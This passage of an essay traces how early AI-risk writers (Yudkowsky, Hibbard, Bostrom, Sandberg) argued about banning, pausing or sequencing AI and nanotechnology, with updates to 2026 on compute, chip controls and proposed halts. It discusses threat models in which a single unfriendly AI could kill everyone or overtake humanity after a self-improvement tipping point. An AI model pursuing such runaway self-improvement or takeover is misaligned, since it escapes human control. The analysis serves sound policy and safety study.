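After weeks of argument, Yudkowsky issued a challenge that he said no supporter of regulation had yet met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The rule also had to improve the chances of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. Hibbard (2003) answered three days later in another *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* message. He proposed that any machine that learns and can perform at least 10¹⁵ operations a second must have human happiness as its only initial goal.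 A program that human experts had trained to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language would measure it. Most weather models don't learn, so they would be exempt, and people with other harmless uses could apply for an exemption and accept inspection.

Hibbard described two ways to enforce the rule. Under the stricter one, only a government project could build such machines, much as only governments may build nuclear weapons. The project's budget would draw talented designers away from outlaws. Under the milder one, private projects could also get licences if they let inspectors join their design teams.

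Hibbard would have concentrated on chips to catch outlaws, because few companies can make them, though anyone can buy them. Manufacturers would give every powerful chip a circuit that detected when the chip was working in a large cluster on a single problem, and shut it down unless the owner had an inspection certificate. The fastest chips would go only to approved computing centres, not to shops. The police would recruit informers, since an ambitious project needs many people and some of them quarrel or take bribes. Treaties would extend the rules abroad, with an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

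Hibbard acknowledged several things that could go wrong. Quantum computers might put enormous power into the hands of anyone with $100 million. Some project might reach human intelligence with a ten-thousandth of the computing he had assumed. Or Saddam Hussein, who was then in hiding after the American invasion of Iraq, might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire brilliant designers to work in a remote part of Kazakhstan. Hibbard wrote that no plan could cover everything, but that the rules had to hold only until the first safe superintelligence could take over the job.

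The limit on computing power answers the challenge, because a court can establish how many operations a machine performs and officials could therefore enforce it. The clause about happiness does not, and it is close to what Yudkowsky had predicted lawmakers would do. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he objected that a superintelligence given an earlier version of Hibbard's goal might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. According to a note in the chapter, Hibbard had already replaced that version with one in which people's expressions of agreement teach the machine what happiness is. A statute based on the first version would have been out of date within a few years, even though a computer scientist who took the danger seriously had proposed it.

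### How many people have to cooperate

In the same chapter, Yudkowsky (2008) extends the objection to a ban into a general rule for judging plans by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if one person or a small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group, such as a legislature, an electorate or the United Nations. A local strategy needs enough talent, money and determination in one place to finish a particular job.

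He wrote that unanimous strategies are unworkable, though people keep proposing them. Majoritarian strategies sometimes work over decades, but they look easier than they are because historians write mostly about the movements that succeeded. Local strategies are usually the most plausible. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but much easier than changing global politics.

Which kind of plan could work for AI depends on what the machines can do to each other and to us.

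| If this is true of AI | Who has to get it right |
|---|---|
| The first AI can't cause a global catastrophe, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from an unfriendly minority | Most developers |
| The first AI can't cause a global catastrophe, and one Friendly AI working with human institutions can hold off any number of unfriendly ones | One project, at some point |
| The first AI past some threshold can kill everyone if it is unfriendly, or protect everyone if it is Friendly | One project, before anyone else and at the first attempt |
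| One AI can kill everyone even if Friendly AIs resist, and no AI can stop people from building more | Everybody, forever |

Nobody can choose which row applies, any more than they can choose the speed of light. Yudkowsky considered the third row the most probable, because he expected intelligence to jump suddenly. He thought the last row was unlikely, but that humanity would be doomed if it applied. He compared that case to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up.

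Yudkowsky's reason was that self-improvement has a tipping point. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, the process dies out after about 1,700 in all (1 divided by 0.0006). If each leads to 1.0006, the process can continue indefinitely. A tiny difference in design could therefore separate a useful program from one that overtakes everybody. Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't calculate this precisely, but he thought it was safer to err on the side of preparing for a sudden jump, because the same preparations would also work for gradual progress.

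Under this scheme, one group can speed up a good technology, most people have to cooperate to slow down a bad one, and stopping one entirely tends to require everybody. A ban on general AI is therefore in the impossible class. Leitl's request to hold the horses until we're ready is different because it means slowing down, which Yudkowsky classes as difficult and majoritarian. If a few defectors need ten years to catch up with the laboratories that stopped, a halt that most countries respect still gains most of those ten years. The halt fails at once only if the defectors are already close to success.

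Two years later, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) summarised the Singularity Institute's position. It mentioned Joy and replied that Friendly AI could bring benefits as enormous as the dangers. It argued that the hope of those benefits, and the advantage AI would give over competitors, would make a restrictive global treaty "difficult to enforce", which is a weaker claim than calling it impossible. The main problem was now that governments and companies would want to build AI, whereas in 2001 it had been that outlaws would be able to.

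They also suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would require new insight, not just faster chips. This weakens the old premise that cheaper computing would bring AI within everyone's reach. It doesn't make a ban any easier, though, because inspectors can't find an idea the way they can find a warehouse of computers. The summary also recommended research on international cooperation, partly to avoid an arms race that the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win. Here the premise about the least careful competitors becomes a reason for governments to reach an agreement.

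By 2015, a writer with the same worries could treat government action as a serious option. In *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, Dewey (2015) named four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the danger of a sudden jump in AI: international coordination, an AI that acts on its own authority, a project that uses AI to gain control of the situation, and some other decisive technological advantage.

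### The premises in 2026

Computing has become cheaper, as Yudkowsky predicted. A single H100, a chip Nvidia announced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ of the low-precision operations used in AI training each second, which is Hibbard's limit for a whole machine. A PlayStation 5 performs about 10¹³ operations a second, ten times the level at which he might have stopped shops from selling chips. If a legislature had enacted his limits in 2003, it would have had to raise them repeatedly or ban a popular games console.

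However, the leading models needed far more computing than his limit. Companies train them on clusters of a hundred thousand or more chips of this kind. At about $30,000 each, a hundred thousand chips cost about $3 billion, so Hibbard's guess about five-billion-dollar computers was a good one. In 2003 Yudkowsky feared that people would "brute-force" AI with enormous computing power and little understanding, which is fairly close to how the companies did it.

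Training a leading model is hard to hide. A cluster of a hundred thousand chips uses around 150 megawatts, as much electricity as a small city. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China since 2022. Smugglers have got some of them through, but assembling a hundred thousand unnoticed would be much harder than moving a few thousand. Training a leading model is still far beyond the means of the lone hacker in Yudkowsky's second premise.

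Enforcing a ban could become impractical again. If better chips and training methods together halved the number of chips needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years, and a small company could train it in a back room. A limit on computing would have to fall every year to keep up, and would eventually restrict ordinary businesses. A halt would slow this trend, since fewer people would be looking for better methods and the chip industry would sell less to AI companies, which are now among its biggest customers. Yudkowsky assumed in 2001 that chips would improve at nearly the same rate whatever happened to AI, which was reasonable when AI researchers bought hardly any of them.

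There is still no "we" in Joy's sense, but a halt in 2026 would need far fewer people to cooperate than one in 2001 would have. The governments of the United States, China and the few countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment could together stop nearly all the largest training runs. In Yudkowsky's terms, a halt is now a majoritarian strategy rather than a unanimous one, for as long as training needs so much hardware. These governments have not agreed to a halt. Chinese companies are some months behind the American leaders, and the American and Chinese governments can each point to the other as a reason to carry on.

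So far, restraint has come only from individual countries and companies. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law, and it would bind only one country if it did. Yudkowsky had allowed for a national measure of this kind in 2001, when he wrote that the United States might at most adopt an official policy against AI.

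Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also tried slowing down on its own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and it continued its smaller-scale research. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

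Six weeks of waiting therefore gained the world about 6 per cent of that time. This supports Yudkowsky's view that one party's restraint achieves little while others continue. It isn't evidence that a ban would fail, because a ban is meant to bind the others as well.

Lawmakers have done better than he expected. The Act targets superintelligence itself, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits, rather than requiring "unbreakable" laws of robotics. In November Casar called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which is nearly the "seed AI" of Yudkowsky's early papers, a priority for the next Congress. Drafting is still a problem. The libertarian magazine *Reason* argued that month, in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, that the bill would cover systems people already use. A ban on AI that builds better AI would also be hard to define.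 Laboratories already use AI to write code and run experiments, so an inspector would have to decide where ordinary help ends, which is much harder than counting the chips in a data centre.

The argument's weakest premise today may be that a ban would give the lead to the least careful developers. It assumes that the present leaders are much safer than whoever would replace them. Yudkowsky's own institute had moved away from this view by 2013. Yudkowsky (2013) wrote in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* that its main concern was less that "bad" actors might build a self-improving AI before good ones did than that nobody knew how to build one with known, stable preferences. If so, a careful team's machine may be nearly as dangerous as a careless team's. Yudkowsky himself later supported a halt.

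In his 2001 arithmetic, this raises the risk of going ahead. If that risk is 50 per cent, and the risk after a failed ban is still 60 per cent, a ban is worth attempting even if it has only about a one-in-six chance of holding. Someone who thinks today's leading companies have the problem largely in hand will keep the risk of going ahead at 20 per cent, and will want to be two-thirds sure that a ban would hold before supporting one.

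## Differential technological development: choosing the order of inventions

People who think that a ban on general AI would fail can still try to influence when it arrives and which other technologies arrive before it. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom recommended this approach, which he called "differential technological development". It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies.

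The order of inventions can matter a great deal. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points out that vaccines didn't have to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, European ships might not have started huge epidemics in the Americas. If space rockets had come well before nuclear weapons, some people might have been living away from the Earth before nuclear war became possible.

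### Bostrom's advice in 2002

Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential, since no ban would be completely effective. An imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies. The ozone layer can recover even if a few factories go on making ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on self-copying nanomachines could kill everyone.

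He thought people had more influence over how fast technologies develop, and perhaps over their order. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could build weapons. In biotechnology, he wanted more research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and he wanted to delay biological weapons as long as possible. He also listed technologies that would help against many threats, including superintelligence, the enhancement of human intelligence, information technology and surveillance.

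Bostrom was much harsher about nanotechnology than about AI. He imagined that a leading laboratory had just built a general assembler, a machine that can make almost anything atom by atom. Designs for destructive nanomachines were already on the internet, other laboratories were close behind, and a reliable defence was much harder to build than a weapon. Sooner or later somebody would release a machine that destroyed the biosphere. Governments would therefore have to limit how assemblers were used, and monitor them thoroughly, until defences were ready.

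If some countries refused to join, the others would first try persuasion and pressure, and then force. Bostrom wrote that a country that went ahead without adequate regulation would commit an act of aggression, and would endanger the world more than if it fired several nuclear missiles in random directions. The attackers should use no more force than necessary and might owe compensation to the country's people. But they could not wait for a visible demonstration of the danger, because the demonstration itself might end humanity.

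He proposed nothing like this for superintelligence, which he wanted early. He wrote that its dangers are ones "we will have to face at some point no matter what", and that in the meantime it would reduce others. It could advise governments, and it would speed up nanotechnology so much that less time would pass between the first dangerous nanomachines and adequate defences.

This difference depends on the claim that superintelligence would make nanotechnology safer, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The difficulty of enforcing a ban can't explain it, because Bostrom thought a coalition could hold back assemblers for a while even though they need no rare materials or large factories. Inevitability can't explain it either, since he expected people to develop nanotechnology too. His limits on assemblers were also only temporary, so he could have proposed a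 temporary restraint on AI, as Leitl had when he wanted to hold off "until we're ready".

Bostrom allowed one main exception. Nanotechnology would make it much easier to copy a human brain into a computer. If that is a better route to superintelligence than programming an AI, it might be better to develop nanotechnology first.

### The argument for AI first

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the fullest version of the argument. If superintelligence comes first, people have to survive it, and it may then protect them from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, they have to survive both. He concluded that the overall risk is probably lowest if people build superintelligence first, carefully but without delay.

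Yudkowsky had made a parallel argument in *Creating Friendly AI*. He said that success with AI would reduce the risk of nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the risk of AI. He believed that AI was intrinsically safer than nanotechnology, but said this was irrelevant. AI is also the only one of these technologies that people can give a conscience. A Friendly AI working in a nanotechnology laboratory could help build defences and refuse to design weapons.

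In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky added that nanotechnology could make AI more dangerous. It would probably provide enormously powerful computers, which would make an AI easier to build but no easier to make Friendly.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction whenever it arrives, that nanotechnology carries a 30 per cent risk, and that a superintelligence that turns out well removes the nanotechnology risk completely. If AI comes first, the total risk is 20 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent, so the total risk is 44 per cent.

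| Risk from AI | Risk from nanotechnology | Total risk, AI first | Total risk, nanotechnology first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 55% |
| 90% | 5% | 90% | 90.5% |

Developing AI first is better in every row, including the last, where AI is by far the larger danger. Anyone who objects to this order therefore has to argue that AI would be safer if it came later, not just that AI is the greatest risk.

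Bostrom accepted this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he wrote that arguments for an early arrival assume that the risk of creating superintelligence doesn't depend on the date. If the risk falls over time, delay might be better, especially if superintelligence is much more dangerous than the other technologies. In the second row, developing nanotechnology before AI becomes the better order if the extra years bring the risk from AI below about 44 per cent. In the first row, no reduction in the risk from AI would be enough, because nanotechnology alone is more dangerous than AI.

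In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that waiting would only put AI within more people's reach, and he wrote that delaying research on Friendly AI "will not make it any easier to develop Friendliness". He was right about delaying the safety research, but delaying AI itself could still be useful, since the safety research could continue in the meantime. Some philosophers reply that the solution to the safety problem will come from progress in AI, so any delay in AI delays the solution too. Researchers do now learn a lot about safety from experiments on real models. But that is a reason to build models that are safe enough to study, and a much weaker reason to launch a superintelligence early.

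The dangers that a superintelligence might remove have also changed, and are now mainly nuclear war and engineered diseases. In 2002 Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology above every other cause of extinction, but nobody has built a general assembler or seems close to building one. Suppose nuclear war and engineered diseases carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction each year, or about 1 per cent over ten years, and the risk from AI is 50 per cent. A ten-year wait is then worthwhile if it lowers the AI risk by more than about half a percentage point. The argument for developing AI first was reasonable on Bostrom's 2002 premises, but it is weak for anyone who now thinks that AI is the largest danger and that safety research is making progress.

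### Maxipok and maximin

Choosing the order of inventions requires a standard for comparing outcomes. Bostrom proposed one he called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He offered it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole, and accepted that morality has other aims.

He contrasted it with maximin, which means choosing the action with the best worst case. People cannot eliminate every risk of extinction. Bostrom's example is a change in the structure of empty space that might have started in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could reach the Earth at any moment. The worst case is therefore extinction under every policy, and the only way to improve it is to make the time before it more enjoyable. Maximin implies, he wrote, that we should "all start partying as if there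 were no tomorrow".

Suppose one policy has a 10 per cent chance of ending in extinction, while another has an 8 per cent chance but makes everyone poorer for ten years. Under maxipok, people should choose the second. Under maximin, they should choose the first, because extinction is possible either way and they would be richer until it came.

An obvious drawback of maxipok is that it would count a war that killed half of humanity as okay if the survivors eventually recovered, and another century of malaria as okay too. Someone who follows the rule strictly will compare two orders of invention only by their effect on existential risk, and will ignore the people who die waiting for a cure except where their deaths affect that risk. Bostrom's later analysis for people now alive gives such different advice because it counts the decades of life that many of them would lose to delay.

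### Comparison with the two principles

In a note to the 2002 paper, Bostrom wrote that the precautionary principle's "core wisdom" is that people have to act on their best estimate of a risk. He thought that stronger versions, such as those that assign the burden of proof, easily become "unreasonably simplistic". He cited a handbook on the principle by Joel Tickner and colleagues and an article about it by Kenneth Foster and colleagues in *Science*, both from 2000. So he accepted something close to Rio and rejected Wingspread's approach to the burden of proof, two years before More attacked it.

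| | Rio and Wingspread | More's principle | Differential technological development |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials judge | One activity or threat | One technology and the restrictions on it | Several technologies and their order |
| Inconclusive evidence | Rio: no reason to postpone measures. Wingspread: the proponent loses | The innovator wins | Officials act on their best estimate |
| Threats that have never happened | Count, even if unproven | Rank below known threats | Can outrank everything else |
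| Cost of restraint | Rio: measures must be cost-effective. Wingspread: officials look at alternatives | Officials count all the lost benefits | Mainly the lost protection against other dangers |
| Freedom to innovate | Not presumed | Presumed | Not presumed, but faster protective work restricts nobody |
| Usual measure | Restriction or a safer alternative | Compensation, repair and narrow restrictions | Money for protective work and delay for dangerous work |

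Differential technological development agrees with Rio that officials may act before anyone has proved harm, and with More that they should consider what a restriction would prevent people from having. The main difference is in the first row. Under either principle, an official has to decide how to respond to an application to release the invented soil bacterium. Under Bostrom's approach, the official would have asked some years earlier which research to fund, and perhaps funded the strain that dies without a special nutrient so that it was ready before the ordinary one.

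Differential technological development doesn't entirely replace the two principles. If the dangerous technology is ready and the protective one isn't, somebody has to decide whether to hold back the dangerous one, and on what evidence. Bostrom would use the best available estimate, but experts disagree about the estimate, so the decision may again depend on who has to prove what.

The approach is easier to follow when it means speeding technologies up rather than slowing them down. In what Yudkowsky called "selective support", people pick a technology they like and try to accelerate it. Every supporter helps a little, whereas a ban does nothing until its supporters have a lot of political power. Sandberg makes a related point about mistakes. If 20 laboratories each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that a harmful project is a good idea, the chance that at least one goes ahead is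 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). The same effect helps protective projects. If 20 funders each have only a 20 per cent chance of seeing such a project's value, the chance that at least one pays for it is about 99 per cent.

### Telling dangerous work from protective work

The approach requires people to know in advance which technologies are dangerous. Sandberg gives two examples of people misjudging this. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on how surfaces reflect radar waves and let him publish it. American engineers translated it and used it to design a stealth bomber.

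Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from what defines the technology, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. Before anyone built a nuclear bomb, physicists could tell it would be far more destructive than a chemical one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Prediction is hardest for general-purpose technologies such as AI, whose uses are too varied to foresee.

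Even research meant to be protective can speed up the development of dangerous technology. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour, and several of them regarded this as safety research. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which drew heavy investment into the field. The method made models better behaved, but it also made them much more useful, which gave companies a reason to build more powerful ones.

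Bostrom listed surveillance both as a technology to promote and as something that might help a misguided world government stop progress permanently. In a note, he addressed this danger by proposing that citizens should be able to watch the agencies that watch them. He also thought that work which helps attack and defence equally is neutral, or good if a responsible country does it. But nearly every government considers itself responsible, so this exception could justify an arms race.

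Despite these difficulties, the idea is still useful because some cases are clear. Better masks and faster vaccines protect people from engineered diseases and are hard to use as weapons. Sandberg's main example is encryption. Future quantum computers should be able to break most of the codes that now protect secrets, so cryptographers are already replacing them with codes designed to resist such computers. The method works best where the threat is specific and the remedy acts on it directly.

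### Later versions

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) extended the idea to the order in which a civilisation gains technology and wisdom. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. One ball might be black, meaning a technology that is easy to make, causes extremely widespread harm and can't be defended against. Nuclear weapons might have been like that if they hadn't needed rare and expensive material. A civilisation that keeps drawing before it can coordinate well enough to control such a technology may eventually destroy itself. But he also warned that a system able to watch the whole world's population could become a permanent tyranny, and that clumsy attempts at foresight could increase the total risk.

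Some readers concluded that Bostrom had changed sides. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015), in an essay also called *Superintelligence*, read Bostrom's book as a case for regulating advanced AI heavily and perhaps restricting it to a few researchers approved by governments. Bostrom is more tentative in the book, and he still prefers superintelligence to come before nanotechnology, but he puts much more weight on solving the control problem first.

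In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and several colleagues, including Sandberg, turned the idea into a general principle for research policy called "differential technology development". They proposed that funders and governments look for technologies that reduce each other's risks, and try to influence the order in which they are developed. Sandberg divides protective technologies into three kinds. Safety technologies, such as electronic locks on nuclear weapons, change the dangerous thing itself. Defensive technologies limit the harm without changing its source. Substitutes, such as solar power in place of coal, provide the same benefit with less risk.

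All three kinds of technology exist for AI. Alignment research is a safety technology, and secure software is a defence against AI hackers. Today's AI could be a substitute for superintelligence, since some campaigners for longevity research hope it will help find treatments for ageing, which would remove one of the strongest reasons to hurry towards superintelligence. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence partly supports them, because in his model such treatments can push the best launch date back by decades. Sandberg describes the argument for developing AI first as still "widely debated".

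Other writers wanted protection without a powerful central authority. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2018), a paper on the Foresight Institute's website, looks for ways to reduce the risks of nanotechnology and general AI that avoid centralised "solutions", and treats trustworthy computer security as necessary for all of them. Its approach to enforcement is almost the opposite of Bostrom's, whose coalition would have attacked countries that refused to be monitored.

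Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularised a similar approach in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He was responding to the investor Marc Andreessen, whose *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* had named the precautionary principle as an enemy. Buterin called his alternative "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, and the *d* also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. He wanted faster work on vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software, and tools that help people judge whether information is true.

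In January 2025 Buterin acknowledged that speeding up defences might not work quickly enough if superintelligence arrived within a few years. He suggested holding people legally liable for the harm their AI does and, if that wasn't enough, giving international bodies a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, treat AI much as Bostrom's paper treated nanotechnology. They worry that one country's rapid progress could upset the balance of power, and that terrorists could use capable AI to make viruses or attack computer systems. They expect rivals to sabotage a government that tries to dominate the world through AI, by means ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on its data centres, and they compare this to nuclear deterrence. Such sabotage resembles what Bostrom thought a coalition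 might have to do to a country that insisted on developing assemblers without regulation.

Yudkowsky's later position is closer still. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, enforced by military strikes on data centres if necessary. They would like people to become more intelligent before anyone tries again. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky had advised against waiting for improvements in human intelligence because he thought they would probably take too long.

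## How far the dispute shaped the early AI-risk writers

In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that nobody could halt general AI, but he now campaigns for a halt. He might have held the earlier view because he developed it on mailing lists where few people supported the precautionary principle.

The dates rule out the narrower of the two versions of this explanation, at least for the early AI-risk writers' founding arguments. More wrote his principle in 2004, too late to have convinced them, when they made those arguments, that whoever wants a restriction has to prove the case for it. Yudkowsky published his case against a ban in June 2001, and Bostrom was already working on his paper about existential risks. In *Keeping AI at bay*, an email from that April, Yudkowsky (2001) interrupts his argument to ask Bostrom whether the paper is out yet.

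In the broad version, people in these circles already disliked restraint, and More's proactionary principle only put the dislike into words. A halt therefore looked to them like something only enemies of technology would want. The dates fit this version, since More called Joy's proposal a "utopian fantasy" in May 2000, a year before Yudkowsky published.

### "Luddites" and "technophobic panic"

The policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* starts with people who, "rather than choosing between changes, try to stop change entirely". Yudkowsky calls them the "antitechnology opposition" and says they flinch from the idea of a technology, then need to believe that they can prevent it. He predicts that "the Luddites", after complaining for years that technology has no conscience, will scream the first time a Friendly AI refuses to aim cigarette adverts at people. If the public turns against AI,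 he thinks the most likely cause will be a "technophobic panic reaction".

These insults matter because two of his premises depend on them. He thought campaigners for relinquishment were unlikely to plan for AI arriving anyway, or to care if their campaign held back Friendly AI more than carelessly built AI. He also thought it "spectacularly unlikely" that any such group would understand how AI minds might differ from human ones, so he expected a campaign to spread false ideas and damage safety research as well.

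Both premises raise his estimate of the risk after a failed ban, and his result depends heavily on that estimate. If he had expected campaigners to protect safety research, he might have lowered the estimate enough to conclude that even an unlikely ban was worth trying. The attitudes of his circle could therefore have changed his conclusion, even though he never appealed to them as a principle.

He offered little evidence for either premise beyond his impression of the campaigners, and he had counterexamples available. Joy had co-founded a computer company. Leitl, who wanted a delay, was arguing with him on a transhumanist mailing list. Even Leitl wrote "Relinquishment, shmerlinquishment" to mock Joy's term.

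By 2004 the two disputes had merged, at least for some transhumanists. That May, the longevity blog Fight Aging! introduced More's proactionary principle as an answer to "anti-biotech, luddite groups". Another post about More's draft called relinquishment "the path of the precautionary principle" and blamed it for millions of avoidable deaths from disease and ageing. The blog was about medicine, not AI, but a reader who called for a halt to AI would have sounded like the people it blamed for those deaths.

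In his 2016 essay for IEET, the social theorist Fuller wrote that "of course" Bostrom, as a founder of contemporary transhumanism, does not wish to stop AI research. Fuller was guessing at Bostrom's motive, and Bostrom's papers give other reasons for not stopping the research.

### What Yudkowsky thought of More's principle

The early AI-risk writers rarely commented directly on the proactionary principle. The clearest comment dates from 8 November 2005, when More asked the Extropy Institute's mailing list for opinions on his nearly final draft. Hal Finney, a regular on the list, answered first. He thought the components of More's principle were a much better foundation for progress than anything like the precautionary principle, but he doubted the advice on forecasting. Recent research discussed on the list suggested that people predict poorly when they imagine scenarios and judge how likely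 they are.

Yudkowsky agreed and went further. He wrote that people perform cost-benefit analyses largely to calm their anxiety or to avoid blame if things go wrong, and that preventing a catastrophe is much harder. He gave his own 2001 policy chapter as an example. Anyone can produce a risk analysis, he wrote, because all you have to do is "quantify your ignorance", but nature may kill you anyway.

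He then divided More's principle in two and accepted it for medicines. He argued that humanity survives about 55 million deaths every year, so regulators should weigh the people a drug may kill against the people it will save. Following the proactionary principle will occasionally kill a few thousand people in full public view, while the precautionary principle "kills many more people, but silently".

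He rejected the proactionary principle for existential risks, calling it "the creed of someone who can never really be hurt". He compared humanity to a person who doesn't age but can still have accidents. If the chance of a fatal accident is one in a thousand each year, such a person has an even chance of dying within about 700 years, and will certainly die eventually. Humanity is in the same position once extinction becomes possible, so the dangerous period has to be short. A rule made for survivable mistakes can't guide people through that period, because they have to avoid every fatal one.

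By late 2005, Yudkowsky had read More's principle, accepted it for drugs and rejected it for extinction risks. He did not reconsider his opposition to a ban on AI, as he would have had to if it had depended on the principle. His reasoning about the dangerous period gives him a different motive. A Friendly AI might end that period, while a halt would prolong it, unless the other dangers were small or people used the time to make AI safe.

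He had used made-up percentages to justify his view that a halt was worse. His distrust of his own 2001 analysis ought to have made him less sure of that view, but he concluded instead that surviving would take much more knowledge than anyone had.

Comparable remarks by Bostrom, Sandberg or Goertzel are hard to find. Version 1.0 lists the keynote participants whose statements More drew on, and none of the three is among them. Their silence is weak evidence, because people may ignore a principle they find irrelevant or one they find too obvious to discuss. Bostrom had, however, commented on the precautionary principle in a note to his 2002 paper.

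### Comparing one danger with another

Yudkowsky began the comparative part of his 2001 policy chapter by quoting Machiavelli's advice to rulers that no course is safe and that prudence means "picking the less bad as good". Nearly all of Yudkowsky's arguments against a halt follow this advice. He asks whether AI or nanotechnology should come first, or whether a careful project or an outlaw will win, and chooses whichever he thinks makes extinction less likely.

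The chapter has one passage that resembles More's presumption of freedom. After about three pages of practical objections to regulation, Yudkowsky adds the ethical objection that the attitude "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" doesn't work well as a social process, because it fails as soon as somebody else says the same thing. A libertarian would welcome this reason to distrust regulators of any kind. But it takes up two sentences, and the chapter would reach the same conclusion without it.

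Bostrom departed further from the libertarian position. He favored having a coalition attack countries that developed nanotechnology without adequate controls, a view hard to reconcile with a presumption that inventors should be free.

Some people on the same lists also wanted restraint. Leitl asked for a delay, Hibbard asked for regulation with inspectors and informers, and Hughes, a leading transhumanist, wanted international agencies that could call on military force. All three expected machines to surpass people, so transhumanist belief didn't commit anyone to leaving AI alone. But they were a minority, and Hibbard thought most members of Yudkowsky's list opposed regulation. People tend to examine a view less carefully when nearly everyone they talk to shares it.

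### Historians of transhumanism

Work by the historian of political thought Apolline Taillandier suggests that transhumanists may never have had a single view of restraint. In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021), she studied mainly American sources on cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence from the 1960s onwards. She found three ideas of how a posthuman future would come about, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar, and each belongs to a different kind of liberalism. The Promethean idea depends on the unlimited freedom of individuals to remake themselves, the spontaneous idea on the market's ability to organise knowledge, and the scalar idea on adding up people's interests rationally over the long term.

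More's writing fits the first two, since he began with self-transformation and spontaneous order, and his principle protects the freedom to experiment. Bostrom's calculations about future generations fit the third. Someone who adds up interests over the long term will accept a ban whenever its benefits outweigh its harms, and will count lost freedom as only one harm among many. Taillandier calls these ideas partly conflicting, which fits with Yudkowsky agreeing with More about drugs but disagreeing with him about extinction.

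Her companion essay, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, distinguishes three visions: a libertarian one of revolutionary change, a liberal one of the ethical use of enhancement, and a conservative one of reducing existential risk so that intelligence and civilisation survive. "Conservative" is a surprising word for people who hoped to build a superintelligence, but it fits their aim of keeping humanity's options open.

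Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, is much more suspicious. In *Effective Altruism* (2023), she argues that transhumanists began to stress safety partly as a strategy, because admitting the dangers of their favourite technologies in advance protected them from criticism while they went on advocating those technologies. Her best evidence is a 2002 strategy paper in which Hughes advised transhumanists to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and win public support by accepting that governments had to make the technologies safe. She also quotes appeals from the same year in which the Singularity Institute told donors that the Singularity was the most effective way they could spend money on helping people.

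According to Gleiberman, the early writers didn't want a halt because they wanted superintelligence, and worrying about its safety was part of getting it. This explanation doesn't involve the proactionary principle, and it is true of the Singularity Institute in its early years, when it existed to build such a machine. But the Hughes paper shows only what one transhumanist recommended, not that Yudkowsky or Bostrom worried about extinction for tactical reasons. The tactical reading also fits poorly with what happened later, since a campaigner who talks about safety to get superintelligence built has no reason to demand that governments bomb data centres to prevent it.

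### Grace's list of reasons

Katja Grace runs AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) wrote that people worried about extinction had "historically dismissed and ignored" the idea of actively slowing AI down. She had spent months asking people why, and her essay collects the reasons they gave and the motives she suspected. It appeared in December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

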